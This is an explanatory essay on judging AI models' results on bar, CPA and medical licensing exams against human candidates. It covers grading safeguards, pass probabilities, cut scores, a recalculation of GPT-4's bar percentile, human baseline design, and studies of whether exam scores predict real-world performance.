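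The best protection is to follow examiners' practice. Researchers can mix the model's answers with human answers that have official grades, hide which is which, and have the same graders mark them all using the official rubric. A harsh or generous grader then affects both kinds of answer, and scaling removes most of that effect. Bar essays come with a list of expected points, so a model may grade them more reliably than the physics essays, but researchers would need to check this on the human answers first.

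AICPA staff described similar safeguards in 2011 for the software that graded written answers on the CPA exam. They built each scoring model from about 1,000 to 1,200 answers that people had graded, and human graders reviewed the answers of any candidate whose total was close to the passing score. When AICPA added new essays to one section that year, people had to grade them until there were enough answers to build a model.

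### From one result to a probability of passing

A model near the cut score may pass one exam form and fail another. *Comparison of the Performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4* tested both models on three forms of the German medical licensing exam, which has a general passing threshold of 60%. GPT-3.5 averaged 58% but scored 61% on the April 2022 form, so a researcher who used only that form would have reported a pass. The forms had different numbers of images, which the models couldn't see, so the difference in scores may not be due to chance alone.

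Suppose a model's true correct rate on a certain kind of question is 62%, and it needs the equivalent of 60% to pass a new form of 200 questions. A 60% cut score is realistic for the bar exam's multiple-choice part, because linear interpolation in the conversion table puts 60% correct at a score of about 133, half of New York's passing total of 266.

1. The standard error for one run on a new form is √(0.62 × 0.38 / 200), or 3.43 percentage points.
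2. The model's true rate is 2 points above the cut, which is 2 / 3.43 = 0.58 standard errors.
3. On a bell curve, 72% of results lie above a point 0.58 standard errors below the mean.

The model therefore passes about 72% of the time. Counting the outcomes exactly, with 120 correct answers as a pass, raises this by two or three percentage points.

In practice, researchers don't know the true rate. If they estimate it from one run on one 200-question form, the estimate has a standard error as large as the one for the new form. The combined standard error is √2 times as large, and the chance of passing moves closer to 50%.

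| Correct rate | Chance of passing if this is the true rate | Chance of passing if it comes from one run on one form |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | 28% | 34% |
| 60% | 50% | 50% |
| 62% | 72% | 66% |
| 65% | 93% | 85% |
| 70% | 99.9% | 99% |

When the model retakes the same form, only run-to-run variation can change its score. If it averages 62% on that form with a standard deviation of 1.6 points between runs, it will pass about 90% of the time.

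For an exam with several parts, researchers also have to combine the results. A model with a 72% chance of passing each of the four CPA sections would pass all four at the first attempt only 27% of the time, if the results were independent. The bar exam is passed on the total score, so researchers should combine the uncertainty in all the parts and compare the total with the cut score. GPT-4's multiple-choice score has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, or 5 scaled points, on a new version of the exam, which is small compared with its total score's 27-point margin over the cut score of 270. The essay grades add more uncertainty, and researchers can't estimate how much without independent grades.

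Papers should report this probability instead of just a pass, and state the cut score used to calculate it. For the model above, a paper could write, "The model answered 62% of 200 questions correctly, and we estimate a 66% chance that it would pass a new form with a cut score equivalent to 60%." Counting passes is less informative than using the scores. GPT-4o passed the Korean exam five times out of five, but that count alone is consistent with a true pass rate as low as 57%. Its scores are much stronger evidence of a high pass rate, because even the lowest was 18 points above the required average.

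### When the standard changes or is secret

GPT-4's score of 297 is from the bar exam that the NextGen bar exam is now replacing. The old conversion chart and cut scores don't apply to the new scale, and rescaling 297 to fit it would be meaningless because the exam is different. Researchers can still test a new model on old questions and say whether it meets the old standard, if they name the exam. To make a claim about the new exam, they need NextGen questions, including the written tasks, and a NextGen cut score.

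The change to the CPA exam is easier to miss because the passing score is still 75. AICPA carried out new passing-score studies for the redesigned exam of January 2024, according to NASBA's *ERB Report on 2024 Examination* (2024). The Board of Examiners then set a new standard for each section after analysing results from the first quarter of 2024, as AICPA explained when it released the pass rates. A 75 from 2023 and a 75 from 2026 therefore represent different standards on different material, so the early results for GPT-3.5 can't support a claim about passing the current exam.

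Some examiners, including NCEES, which runs the US Fundamentals of Engineering exam, never publish their cut score. Pursnani and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore can't claim that ChatGPT would pass that exam. This is safer than their later statement in the same paper that GPT-4's best result, 75.4% on 134 practice questions, "can be reasonably considered a passing grade".

Researchers in this position can calculate the chance of passing for a range of possible cut scores. The real engineering exam has 110 questions. If the practice questions are equally hard and representative, GPT-4's result would give these chances on a new form:

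| Cut score, as a correct rate | GPT-4's chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 60% | over 99% |
| 65% | 97% |
| 70% | 83% |
| 75% | 53% |
| 80% | 20% |

Readers with reason to think the cut score is below 65% can be fairly confident that the model passed, but if they suspect it is 75%, a pass and a fail are about equally likely as far as they can tell.

Researchers can also set their own standard. In the Angoff method, which many exam boards use, a panel of practitioners estimates what share of barely qualified candidates would answer each question correctly, and the average of these estimates becomes the cut score. The method would also work for questions that researchers wrote themselves, such as the 208 in the CPA study. Researchers should then report that the model met the panel's standard, not that it passed the licensing exam.

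## Comparing a model with human pass rates and percentiles

In the CPA study, GPT-3.5 answered 57.1% of the auditing questions correctly at its best setting. In 2022, 48.7% of candidates passed the auditing section. These figures don't show that the model did better than people, because the share of questions one test-taker answered correctly can't be usefully compared with the share of candidates who passed.

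### How a small change in scores moves a pass rate

Suppose a 200-question exam requires 120 correct answers to pass, and every candidate gets 119. The pass rate is zero. If each candidate gets one more question right, the pass rate rises to 100%, although the average score rises by only half a percentage point.

Real candidates differ from one another, so their pass rate changes more gradually. The next table assumes that correct rates follow a bell curve and that the cut score is 60% correct. A standard deviation of 10 points is roughly the spread among candidates on the bar exam's multiple-choice half.

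| Average correct rate | Pass rate, standard deviation of 2 points | Pass rate, standard deviation of 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 56% | 2% | 34% |
| 58% | 16% | 42% |
| 60% | 50% | 50% |
| 62% | 84% | 58% |
| 64% | 98% | 66% |

A human pass rate depends on how many questions candidates get right, how much their scores vary, and the cut score. The pass rate alone is therefore not enough to calculate the average share of questions answered correctly.

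Bommarito and colleagues set GPT-3.5's share of correct answers on each CPA section beside the share of candidates who passed that section in 2022, which was 48.7% for auditing, 59.7% for business environment, 44.9% for financial accounting and 61.1% for tax and business law. They warn readers not to compare the two directly. In a direct comparison, GPT-3.5 would appear to beat candidates on the first three sections and trail them on tax and business law, where it answered 53.1% of questions correctly. But the 61.1% pass rate may only mean that candidates prepare well for that section. A fair comparison would need the share of questions that candidates answer correctly, which AICPA doesn't publish.

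The paper's conclusion is less careful than its warning, describing GPT-3.5 as approaching or matching "anecdotal test-taker performance". It cites the annual failure rate, about 45–55%, as a sign of how hard the exam is. No human candidates took the 208 questions, so the study has no measured human performance to compare with GPT-3.5's.

GPT-4 can be properly compared with human test-takers on the bar exam because NCBE has published their average correct rate. GPT-4 answered 75.7% of questions correctly, compared with the human average of 68%. Its estimated scaled score of 157 can also be compared with the mean of 140.7 that NCBE announced for July 2026, because NCBE adjusts scaled scores for the difficulty of each form.

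### The latest pass rates and why they change

The bar figures below come from The Bar Examiner's *2025 Statistics Snapshot* (2026) and the medical ones from USMLE. The CPA figures are AICPA's for the first half of 2026, as listed in CPA Exam Guide's *CPA Exam News Round Up* (2026).

| Exam | Group or section | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Bar exam, 2025 | All candidates | 63% |
| | First-timers | 76% |
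| | Repeaters | 34% |
| CPA core sections, January–June 2026 | Auditing | 49% |
| | Financial accounting | 43% |
| | Taxation and regulation | 67% |
| CPA specialist sections, January–June 2026 | Business analysis and reporting | 44% |
| | Information systems and controls | 67% |
| | Tax compliance and planning | 80% |
| USMLE Step 1, 2025 | US schools / other schools | 91% / 72% |
| USMLE Step 2, 2024–2025 | US schools / other schools | 97% / 87% |
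| USMLE Step 3, 2025 | US schools / other schools | 96% / 85% |

Human pass rates can change a lot even when the exam's standard stays the same. On the CPA exam's information systems section, the pass rate rose from 51% in the first quarter of 2024 to 72% in the second quarter of 2025, according to AICPA & CIMA. A model that gave the same answers in both quarters would have got the same score, but the human pass rate it was compared with would have been 21 percentage points higher in the second.

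Passing scores can also change. FindLaw reports that Washington's supreme court lowered the state's passing score on the bar exam by six points and applied the change to people who had taken it since 2020, which let some candidates who had failed qualify without retaking it.

One large state can distort a national pass rate. In 2025, 39% of repeaters passed the bar exam in February but only 28% in July. California accounts for nearly all of that gap, according to the state figures in The Bar Examiner's *First-Time Exam Takers and Repeaters in 2025* (2026). There, 62% of repeaters passed in February, when the state left the MBE out of its exam, and 12% passed in July, when it brought the MBE back. Without California, the national rates for repeaters are 33% and 32%.

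### Why 100 runs are not 100 candidates

If a researcher runs a model 100 times, the share of runs that reach the cut score looks like a pass rate. The model in the earlier example averages 62% on a form with a 60% cut score, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points between runs, so it passes about 90% of the time. In a group of people with the same average but a standard deviation of 10 points, 58% pass. The model's figure is higher only because its scores vary less.

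Candidates vary because they went to different schools, studied different amounts and have different strengths. Runs of one model share the same training and differ only by chance, so a hundred runs are more like one candidate sitting the same exam a hundred times with no memory of earlier attempts. Testing a hundred different models wouldn't produce a pass rate comparable to a human one either, because the result would depend on which models the researcher chose.

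Rerunning a model on an exam differs from a person retaking one. People who retake an exam have already failed it, which is the main reason their pass rates are low. They usually study before trying again, and they take a new form of the exam. A model learns nothing between runs, and researchers normally give it the same form each time. Even on new forms, a model with a 50% chance of passing each one would pass at least one of three 88% of the time without improving.

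USMLE's figures for repeaters count exams rather than people, so someone who fails three retakes in a year adds three failures. State bar authorities count anyone who hasn't taken the exam in that state before as a first-timer, even if they failed it in another state. By that count, 31% of the 2025 candidates were repeaters, but the share was 35% in NCBE's own records, which track people across states. A single run on a held-out exam is the fairest counterpart to a human first attempt.

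### How GPT-4's 298 became the 90th percentile

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported that the model scored 298 out of 400 on the bar exam, in the top 10% of test-takers. A footnote in the preprint of the bar study by Katz and colleagues gives a similar ranking, based on "a percentile chart from a recent exam administration".

*Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, by Martínez, examines the evidence for OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 scored around the 90th percentile. NCBE doesn't publish percentiles for the Uniform Bar Exam, and OpenAI's report lists official score distributions for other exams but not for the bar. The best-known charts online come from Illinois, which ran its own, similar exam until 2019 and released percentiles for it. On the February 2019 chart, a score of 300 is at the 90th percentile. OpenAI probably based its claim on this chart, though it didn't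 cite one.

February test-takers are a poor comparison group, because most of them have already failed the bar exam. The median score in Illinois, converted to the 400-point scale, was about 264 in February and 282 in July. GPT-4's score is at about the 68th percentile on the July chart.

Even the July group includes people who are retaking the exam, so Martínez also estimated GPT-4's rank among first-timers and among those who passed.

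| Reference group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates, Illinois | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates, Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-timers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-timers who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

For the last group, the journal article puts a score of 298 at the 45th percentile in its results section and tables, but at the 48th in its abstract, introduction and discussion. Another of its tables lists the 48th percentile for a score of 300, so the correct figure for 298 is the 45th, and the abstract's figure seems to come from the wrong row.

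The right comparison group depends on the claim. A claim about "test-takers" should cover everyone who takes the exam in a year. Weighting the two Illinois figures by national attendance in February and July 2025 puts GPT-4 at roughly the 74th percentile, although people who took the exam twice are counted twice. A claim about lawyers should use only those who passed, but a rank in that group means less than one on an admission test. Martínez points out that a bar candidate gains almost nothing from scoring above the passing score, so many have no reason to aim for 298.

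His estimates only slightly reduce the improvement between models. Among first-time test takers, GPT-3.5 was at about the 2nd percentile, so GPT-4 still gained about 60 percentile points in one generation.

### Redoing the percentile calculation

NCBE doesn't publish the spread of first-timers' total scores, so Martínez worked it out from their mean, New York's cut score and New York's pass rate. He assumed that scores follow a bell curve. The article doesn't print the pass rate, but 73% reproduces his results closely:

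1. First-timers average 143.8 on multiple choice. Examiners scale the written parts to match, so the mean total should be 2 × 143.8 = 287.6.
2. New York's cut score is 266. If 27% of first-timers fall below it, it lies 0.613 standard deviations below the mean.
3. The standard deviation is therefore (287.6 − 266) / 0.613 = 35.2 points.
4. GPT-4's 298 is (298 − 287.6) / 35.2 = 0.295 standard deviations above the mean, and 62% of a bell curve lies below that point.
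5. For the group that passed, he removed everyone below 270, the most common cut score. That is 31% of the curve. Of the remaining 69%, about 44% scored below 298, within a point of his published figure.

The inputs are open to question because the mean is national but the pass rate is from New York, where candidates may be stronger or weaker than average. The next table changes one input at a time, using The Bar Examiner's 2025 pass rates for New York in the second and third rows.

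| Input changed | Standard deviation | Percentile among first-timers | Percentile among those who passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 62nd | 44th |
| Pass rate of 75% (all of 2025) | 32.1 | 63rd | 47th |
| Pass rate of 78% (July 2025) | 27.7 | 65th | 52nd |
| Mean three points lower | 30.4 | 67th | 52nd |
| Mean three points higher | 40.1 | 57th | 39th |

These changes move the estimate by up to five percentile points for first-timers and up to eight for those who passed. No plausible input raises the estimate back to the 90th percentile. A score of 298 would rank that high among first-timers with this mean only if the standard deviation were about 8 points, and then more than 99% of New York's first-timers would pass.

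The 15th-percentile estimate for the written parts is less reliable. Martínez calculated it by removing everyone who scored below 135 on the written half, which assumes that nobody passes with a lower written score. A strong multiple-choice score can make up for weak essays. He concedes that the assumption is implausible but argues that the errors on the two halves offset each other. That seems wrong, because removing low scorers makes the remaining group look stronger on both halves. If scores on the two halves have a correlation of 0.7, GPT-4's written score would rank at about the 19th percentile among those who passed, which is still low. The percentile also depends on essay grades that Martínez himself disputes. He calculates that nine fewer points on the written half would drop GPT-4 from the 48th to the 31st percentile among July candidates.

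Near the middle of a distribution, a small change in score can move the percentile a lot. GPT-4's multiple-choice score has a standard error of about 5 scaled points on a new form, which gives its total a 95% range of roughly 288 to 308. Among first-timers, that range runs from the 50th to the 72nd percentile, without counting uncertainty in the essay grades. The percentile also depends on the prompt. On multiple choice alone, Martínez puts GPT-4 at the 64th percentile of first-timers with his bare prompt and at the 87th with his tailored one. This evidence is not precise enough to support a single percentile to the nearest point.

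### Time, notes and number of attempts

Giving a model extra attempts makes the comparison with human candidates unfair on every type of question, because a candidate submits only one answer to each. This rules out any-of-five scores and scores from a model's best run. Even a majority vote compares several answers from the model with one answer from a person.

Web search gives a model a large advantage over human candidates on a question about a rule they must know by heart. It helps much less when the question supplies all the facts and law, as the bar's performance test does. On the CPA exam's research questions, candidates can consult official guidance during the exam, so a model that gets only the text of the question is at a disadvantage.

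Martínez argues that GPT-4 effectively takes the closed-book bar exam "open-book", because its training has stored so much text in the model. This stretches the term, since someone with the book open can check a citation. Bommarito and colleagues found that about 37% of GPT-3.5's explanations in the CPA study included at least one invented reference or authority. A closed-book exam tests what a candidate can recall, so better recall isn't an unfair advantage unless the model has seen the actual questions.

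The MBE allows six hours for 200 questions, or 108 seconds each. A slow reader may have to guess at the last few, and questions with long stories take longer than short questions about a rule. A six-hour limit would mean little for a model, which can answer all 200 questions at once on different machines. As a measure of knowledge, timed scores probably make people look somewhat worse than they are, by an amount that depends on how many fail to finish. But the limit is part of the exam, so a claim about passing the exam as it stands should use people's timed scores.

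Cost matters to anyone deciding whether to use a model, even though it doesn't change whether a given answer is correct. Researchers should report when they gave one model a far larger budget than another, because the extra spending may explain why that model does better against the same human average.

### Designing a human baseline

A human baseline measures how people perform on the same test as the model. If examiners publish candidates' results for the exact exam form the researchers use, those results are usually the best baseline available. If researchers write their own questions, somebody has to recruit people to answer them. Bommarito and colleagues encouraged readers to try their 208 questions, but readers who choose to test themselves could be anyone from students to partners in accounting firms.

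Reports of human baselines often omit the test conditions. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 reports on tests in which models answer questions about images. Of these, 49 had a human baseline and 47 gave its score, but only one stated a time limit for the people. The audited tests aren't licensing exams, which have official time limits. But if researchers recruited their own test-takers and didn't report a time limit, readers couldn't tell whether people had two minutes per question or twenty.

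*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations in chemistry and biology, covers most of what a reader needs to know about a human baseline. It has companies state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they could use and how their test differed from the model's. A company has to justify summarizing people's scores with a figure that is neither their mean nor the same measure as the model's, such as the best score among ten experts when the model's score is an average. A company with no human baseline should explain why one wasn't appropriate or feasible.

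For a licensing exam, a sound design could look like this:

1. Recruit people who have finished their professional education and will sit the real exam within a few weeks. Record where they studied and whether they have failed before.
2. Give them the same questions as the model. If the researchers removed questions with images, people should skip those too.
3. Apply the official time limit and rules on notes, allow one attempt, and pay a bonus for good scores so that people try hard.
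4. Compare the average correct rate of the group with the model's average over several runs. Report the whole spread of human scores as well, and the share of people above the cut score.
5. Ask the participants for their official results later. If 90% of them pass an exam that 60% of candidates usually pass, the baseline group was unusually strong.

The number of people needed depends on the claim. If correct rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, a sample of 100 people gives the group's average to within about 2 points either way. It gives a pass rate of 70% only to within 9 points, and the model's percentile, if it is near the middle, only to within 10. Halving any of these margins takes four times as many people. A study with 30 candidates can therefore usefully compare the model's correct rate with the average, to within about 4 points, but it shouldn't report a percentile.

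## Whether the same score means the same for a model as for a person

A fair comparison with human candidates shows how a model and people do on the same questions, but licensing bodies use the score to predict whether a person can work safely without supervision. No exam can test all of that work, so examiners rely on the fact that people who can answer the questions usually have other abilities that the exam leaves out.

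The same score may be weaker evidence of a model's other abilities than of a person's. A medical graduate who correctly answers a question about chest pain, for example, has almost certainly spent years around patients and learned to ask about symptoms they don't mention and to notice when an account doesn't fit. The question tests neither skill, but few people learn the answer without picking up some of both, whereas a model can learn the answer from text alone.

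### From a score to a decision

A test score is meaningless by itself and matters only for the inferences people can draw from it, according to No More Marking's *What is the right way of assessing AI?*. The measurement theorist Michael Kane divides these inferences into four steps:

1. Scoring: the marks correctly record what the candidate answered.
2. Generalization: the candidate would do about as well on other questions of the same kind.
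3. Extrapolation: people who do well on such questions also do well at work.
4. Decision: the score is a good enough reason to grant the licence.

The first step needs only accurate answer keys and parsers, and the second needs only enough test questions. Neither helps with the third, which for people depends heavily on the training candidates receive before the exam.

### Four Spanish health exams

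If an exam measures the same thing in models as in people, roughly the same questions should be hard for both. *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models* (García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues, 2026) checked this with the Spanish exams of January 2026, which rank candidates for specialty training. The study used the official answer keys and figures on how many candidates chose each option. It excluded annulled questions, leaving 839 of 889.

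The researchers tested GPT-5.2 at three effort levels and three Claude 4.5 models (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus), each with a neutral and an expert prompt. They ran each of the 12 configurations on the exams once. The table shows the highest and lowest overall scores, both from the neutral prompt. The candidates' averages count blank answers as wrong.

| Exam | Questions | Average candidate | GPT-5.2, high effort | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
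|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 203 | 65.3% | 99.5% | 89.2% |
| Nursing | 220 | 55.9% | 90.5% | 85.5% |
| Psychology | 210 | – | 92.4% | 82.4% |
| Pharmacy | 206 | 61.3% | 97.1% | 84.0% |
| All four | 839 | – | 94.8% | 85.2% |

For each question, the researchers calculated the share of candidates who answered correctly and the share of configurations that did. They ranked the questions by difficulty on each measure and calculated the correlation between the two rankings, which would be 1 if the rankings were identical and about 0 if they were unrelated. The correlation was 0.40 on the 828 questions with complete data, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.34 to 0.45.

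Part of the mismatch comes from the models' high scores. All 12 configurations answered 668 of the 828 questions correctly, so those questions tie for easiest, and a ranking with that many ties can't closely match the human one. To allow for this, the researchers simulated models for which the questions have the same order of difficulty as for people, but which do better on every question by a constant amount. In a simulation like this, the model's odds of answering correctly are the human odds multiplied by a fixed number. If that number were 20, a model would have an 83% chance on a question that 20% of candidates get right, a 95% chance on one that 50% get right, and a 99% chance on one that 80% get right. In 2,000 simulations, the correlation averaged 0.63 and never fell as low as 0.40.

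The difference was clearest on questions that people find hard. All 12 configurations were right on 147 questions that fewer than half of the candidates got right, while the simulation predicted about 51. The study doesn't establish why, but one plausible reason is that people forget rarely used facts more easily than models do. There was no sign of models failing on the basics, since most configurations correctly answered every question that at least 80% of candidates got right. When models were wrong, they chose the candidates' most common wrong answer 64% of the time, about as often as expected from how plausible people found each option.

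This affects how researchers decide whether a model has passed. On many exams, candidates need fewer correct answers to pass a form that people find harder. If a form is harder because it has more questions that people miss and models don't, a model gets the lower pass mark without facing a harder exam. With a correlation of only 0.40, the adjustment that makes human scores fair may not be right for a model.

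**Questions with images.** On the medicine exam, the researchers gave the models the images. The models got 89.9% of the image questions right and 96.6% of the others. On the nursing and pharmacy exams, the software sent only the text, and the models still got 71.2% of the image questions right and 95.1% of the others. These figures can't show how much the images helped, because they come from different exams.

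A score of 71% without the images is far above the 25% expected from guessing. The text may be enough to answer some of these questions, and the options can also give the answer away. In *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025), GPT-5 answered 37.7% of another set of image questions correctly without seeing the images. When the researchers replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones, its score fell to 20.0%, the same as guessing among five, so its earlier success had depended on the original options.

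The researchers couldn't repeat the runs, so their confidence intervals leave out run-to-run variation. The 12 configurations are also closely related, so the share that answer a question correctly is a coarse measure of its difficulty. Random noise of this kind lowers a correlation. The two measures of difficulty shared 18% of their variance, and correcting for a range of assumed noise levels raised this to between 19% and 25%. The simulation implied 46%, so noise alone probably doesn't explain the gap, but only repeated runs could measure the noise.

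García-Hidalgo and colleagues had no data on individual candidates, so they couldn't run the standard tests of whether an exam measures the same ability in two groups. They also didn't test for contamination. They say their results support the scoring step in Kane's framework, give limited evidence on generalization, and leave the link to clinical competence untested. They add that none of this counts against using the exams for people.

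### Removing the right answer

Another way to find out what a score means is to change the questions so that someone who understands the subject should still get them right. One MedQA question describes a newborn whose left foot turns inward but straightens when someone tickles it. The options are a brace, two kinds of surgery and reassurance, which is correct because the condition usually clears up by itself. If "None of the other answers" replaces reassurance, a doctor should still reject the brace and both operations.

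Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, made this change to 100 MedQA questions. A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct in 68 of them. The researchers gave six models both versions of these 68 questions and asked them to reason step by step.

| Model | Original questions | Right answer replaced |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93% | 84% |
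| o3-mini | 96% | 79% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o | 85–93% | 49–62% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 43% |

The paper's text and table are inconsistent about which of the three models in the third row lost the most. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two reasoning models, lost the least.

Bedi and colleagues argue that a model reasoning through the questions would have done equally well on both versions, so the drops suggest that models rely on familiar patterns. But people might also have done worse on the altered questions, which were given only to models. To choose "none", a candidate must be confident enough to reject every other option, and many would expect one of those options to be correct.

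A model can also do the mathematics correctly and still fail the question by choosing a wrong option. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) gives an example in which GPT-5-mini calculated the same sum for an infinite series whether or not the correct option was listed. When it was missing, the model picked the closest number available, even though the instructions had warned that there might be no valid option.

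In *ReMedQA*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests on newer models, altering medical questions in several ways. Replacing the right answer with "None of the provided options" lowered scores the most. At low reasoning effort, GPT-5-mini fell from about 90% to 64%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell to 55%.

In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) ran a closer equivalent of the 2025 test on stronger models: Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. These models chose a wrong option on between 8% and 16% of 300 altered MedQA questions, compared with 21% for o3-mini and 57% for Llama 3.3 70B in the earlier study. The large drops found in 2025 therefore probably no longer describe the best models. But Afrasyab's prompt told the models that one option might say the answer wasn't listed, which made the test easier, so the difference between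 the two studies' results doesn't measure how much models have improved.

In *From Small to Large*, hiding the answer options lowered the average score of 14 models from 82.3% to 50.9%. Losing the chance to guess explains little of this drop, because a model that knew 76% of the answers and guessed the rest from four options would score 82%, and should still score 76% without options. Some questions can't be answered without their options, such as those that ask which of several statements is false. Cocchieri and colleagues removed questions like these and reworded the others. Three of their stronger models then answered 83% to 86% correctly in their own words, only a few points lower than with options.

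Researchers have also hidden the question and shown models only the answer options. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, GPT-5.6 chose the right answer to 52% of 400 legal questions, while DeepSeek R1 got 23%, about the same as guessing. The three models that Cocchieri and colleagues tested this way typically scored 40% to 50% on medical questions. GPT-5-mini worked out the probable condition from the four treatments for the newborn's foot and chose reassurance. That takes medical knowledge, but doctors treating patients don't get four options that are sure to include the right one. These results don't show that a model relies on clues in the options when it can read the question.

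### When members of the public use a model

Doctors have the knowledge that exams test, and they have also practised asking patients the right questions. The randomised trial in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* shows how much can go wrong without that skill. Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 UK adults medical scenarios written by three doctors. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance.

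The researchers randomly assigned each participant to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and mostly relied on web searches or their own knowledge.

When given the scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time. The control group chose the right action about as often as these participants, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

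Much of the loss happened before the models gave any advice. In conversation, the models mentioned a relevant condition only 66% to 73% of the time. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read, the participant's first message left out important information. Participants then lost more by leaving correct suggestions out of their final answers. The models had suggested about two conditions per conversation, only a third of them correct, and participants could not reliably tell which were right. Small differences in wording could also matter. Two people described a bleed around the brain in very similar terms, and a model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

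Bean and colleagues also tested the models on 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions. The exam scores were largely unrelated to how well people did when using the models. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right.

The trial ran from August to October 2024, so the models are now old. The researchers call their results a lower bound on performance and say it's unclear whether better exam scores will help real users. The participants were also imagining an illness, and people with real symptoms might describe them better or worse. Still, the trial shows that a model can answer correctly when given the necessary facts but fail to get those facts from a patient.

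Newer models can also miss gaps in what a patient tells them. An exam question normally includes everything needed to answer it. Afrasyab deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 health conversations and asked the four models from the altered-options test to reply. Two independent clinicians reviewed a sample of 50 replies. One judged that 52% handled the missing information appropriately, and the other judged that 70% did. In the rest, the models answered confidently as if nothing were missing. The true failure rate may be lower, because 14 of the 33 different prompts in the sample still contained enough information for an answer.

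Multiple-choice questions also give candidates a short list of possible answers, which a doctor has to come up with when seeing a patient. Arya Rao and colleagues at Harvard Medical School found that models were accurate on final diagnoses but weaker at listing the possible ones, according to HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026).

### The objection to using exams at all

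Soon after GPT-4's release in 2023, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that professional exams are the wrong test for a model. "It's not like a lawyer's job is to answer bar exam questions all day," they wrote in AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*.

Their argument holds even without contamination in the strict sense, because a model that has never seen a particular question has still read many similar ones and may need less reasoning than a person to answer it. The model loses that advantage when the legal task is to work out the consequences of a new technology or court decision, because it has little similar text to draw on. They also argue that exams overweight subject knowledge, which is what models are best at, and underweight practical skills.

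Eric Martínez re-examined GPT-4's bar exam results. The model did worst on the essays, which he considers closer to lawyers' daily work, according to NYSBA's *Why ChatGPT-4’s Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*. This evidence is weaker than it looks because he also disputes the original study's grading of those essays.

Narayanan and Kapoor wanted researchers to test models on real professional tasks instead, and to study professionals who use AI in their work. There are three main replies to their objection.

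Exams are imperfect for people too. A bar exam leaves out much of what lawyers do, but states use it alongside other requirements, such as law school, that cover some of what the exam misses. A model has met none of those other requirements. The use of imperfect exams for people supports counting a model's score as one source of evidence, but it doesn't justify treating a model that passes as the equivalent of a newly licensed professional.

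**Testing a model on its own may understate what it can do as part of a larger system.** A company would rarely use a model without search, documents or tools. Bedi and colleagues acknowledge that they tested models only in a zero-shot setting, without letting them look anything up. On accounting exams, adding worked examples, step-by-step reasoning and tools raised GPT-4's average score from 69.6% to 85.1%.

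Building a system around a model doesn't always raise its exam score. In the Spanish study, OpenEvidence's medical search engine scored 82.6% on the 172 medicine questions for which the researchers had its answers, while GPT-5.2 scored 99.5% on the full exam. A chatbot run by the education company that funded the study scored 80.4% across the four exams, lower than any of the 12 main configurations, but it may have been designed for teaching rather than answering exam questions. Researchers have to test the finished system because its score could be higher or lower than the model's own.

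**Scores still track progress.** They clearly did for several years, as the best MedQA score rose from 60.2% in 2022 to over 95% and models became much more useful. Cocchieri and colleagues criticize multiple-choice tests but still consider them a practical way to compare models and a necessary part of assessing medical knowledge.

A test stops tracking progress once most models get nearly everything right. On Vals AI's *MedQA leaderboard* (2026), the top model in April 2026 was still o1, which OpenAI released in 2024. It scored 96.52%, and the next nine models were within 0.7 points of it. Harder exams leave more room for improvement. The 61 models in *Medmarks* averaged about 24% on MedXpertQA, a set of expert-level medical questions, although that average includes many small models.

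### Exam scores beside paid work

The Remote Labor Index is close to the kind of test that Narayanan and Kapoor asked for. It gives AI agents freelance projects that professionals have already completed, and counts how often the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high reasoning effort.

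GPT-5 and o3 were both available before October 2025, and both score about 96% on MedQA in Vals AI's tests. At that time, a model could get a near-perfect exam score and still fail almost every paid project. Since then, success on the index has risen more than sixteenfold, while MedQA scores have had almost no room to rise. The index also separates current models much better than MedQA does. Anthropic reports about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, half of Fable 5.2's score.

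These results support the objection that exams are a poor guide to professional work, but they also show that agents can now do some of that work. In 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor called the idea that ChatGPT could replace professionals far-fetched. That judgement looks weaker now that an agent can match a professional on two projects in five.

Exams can be compared with the index only indirectly, because freelance projects are not the practice of law or medicine. An agent may also fail a project because it can't handle the files or software, even if it has the knowledge. A licensing exam tests whether a candidate meets the minimum for safe practice, whereas a project in the index passes only if the work is as good as what a paid professional delivered. Claude Fable 5.2 might therefore have met a minimum standard on some of the 58.7% of projects it failed.
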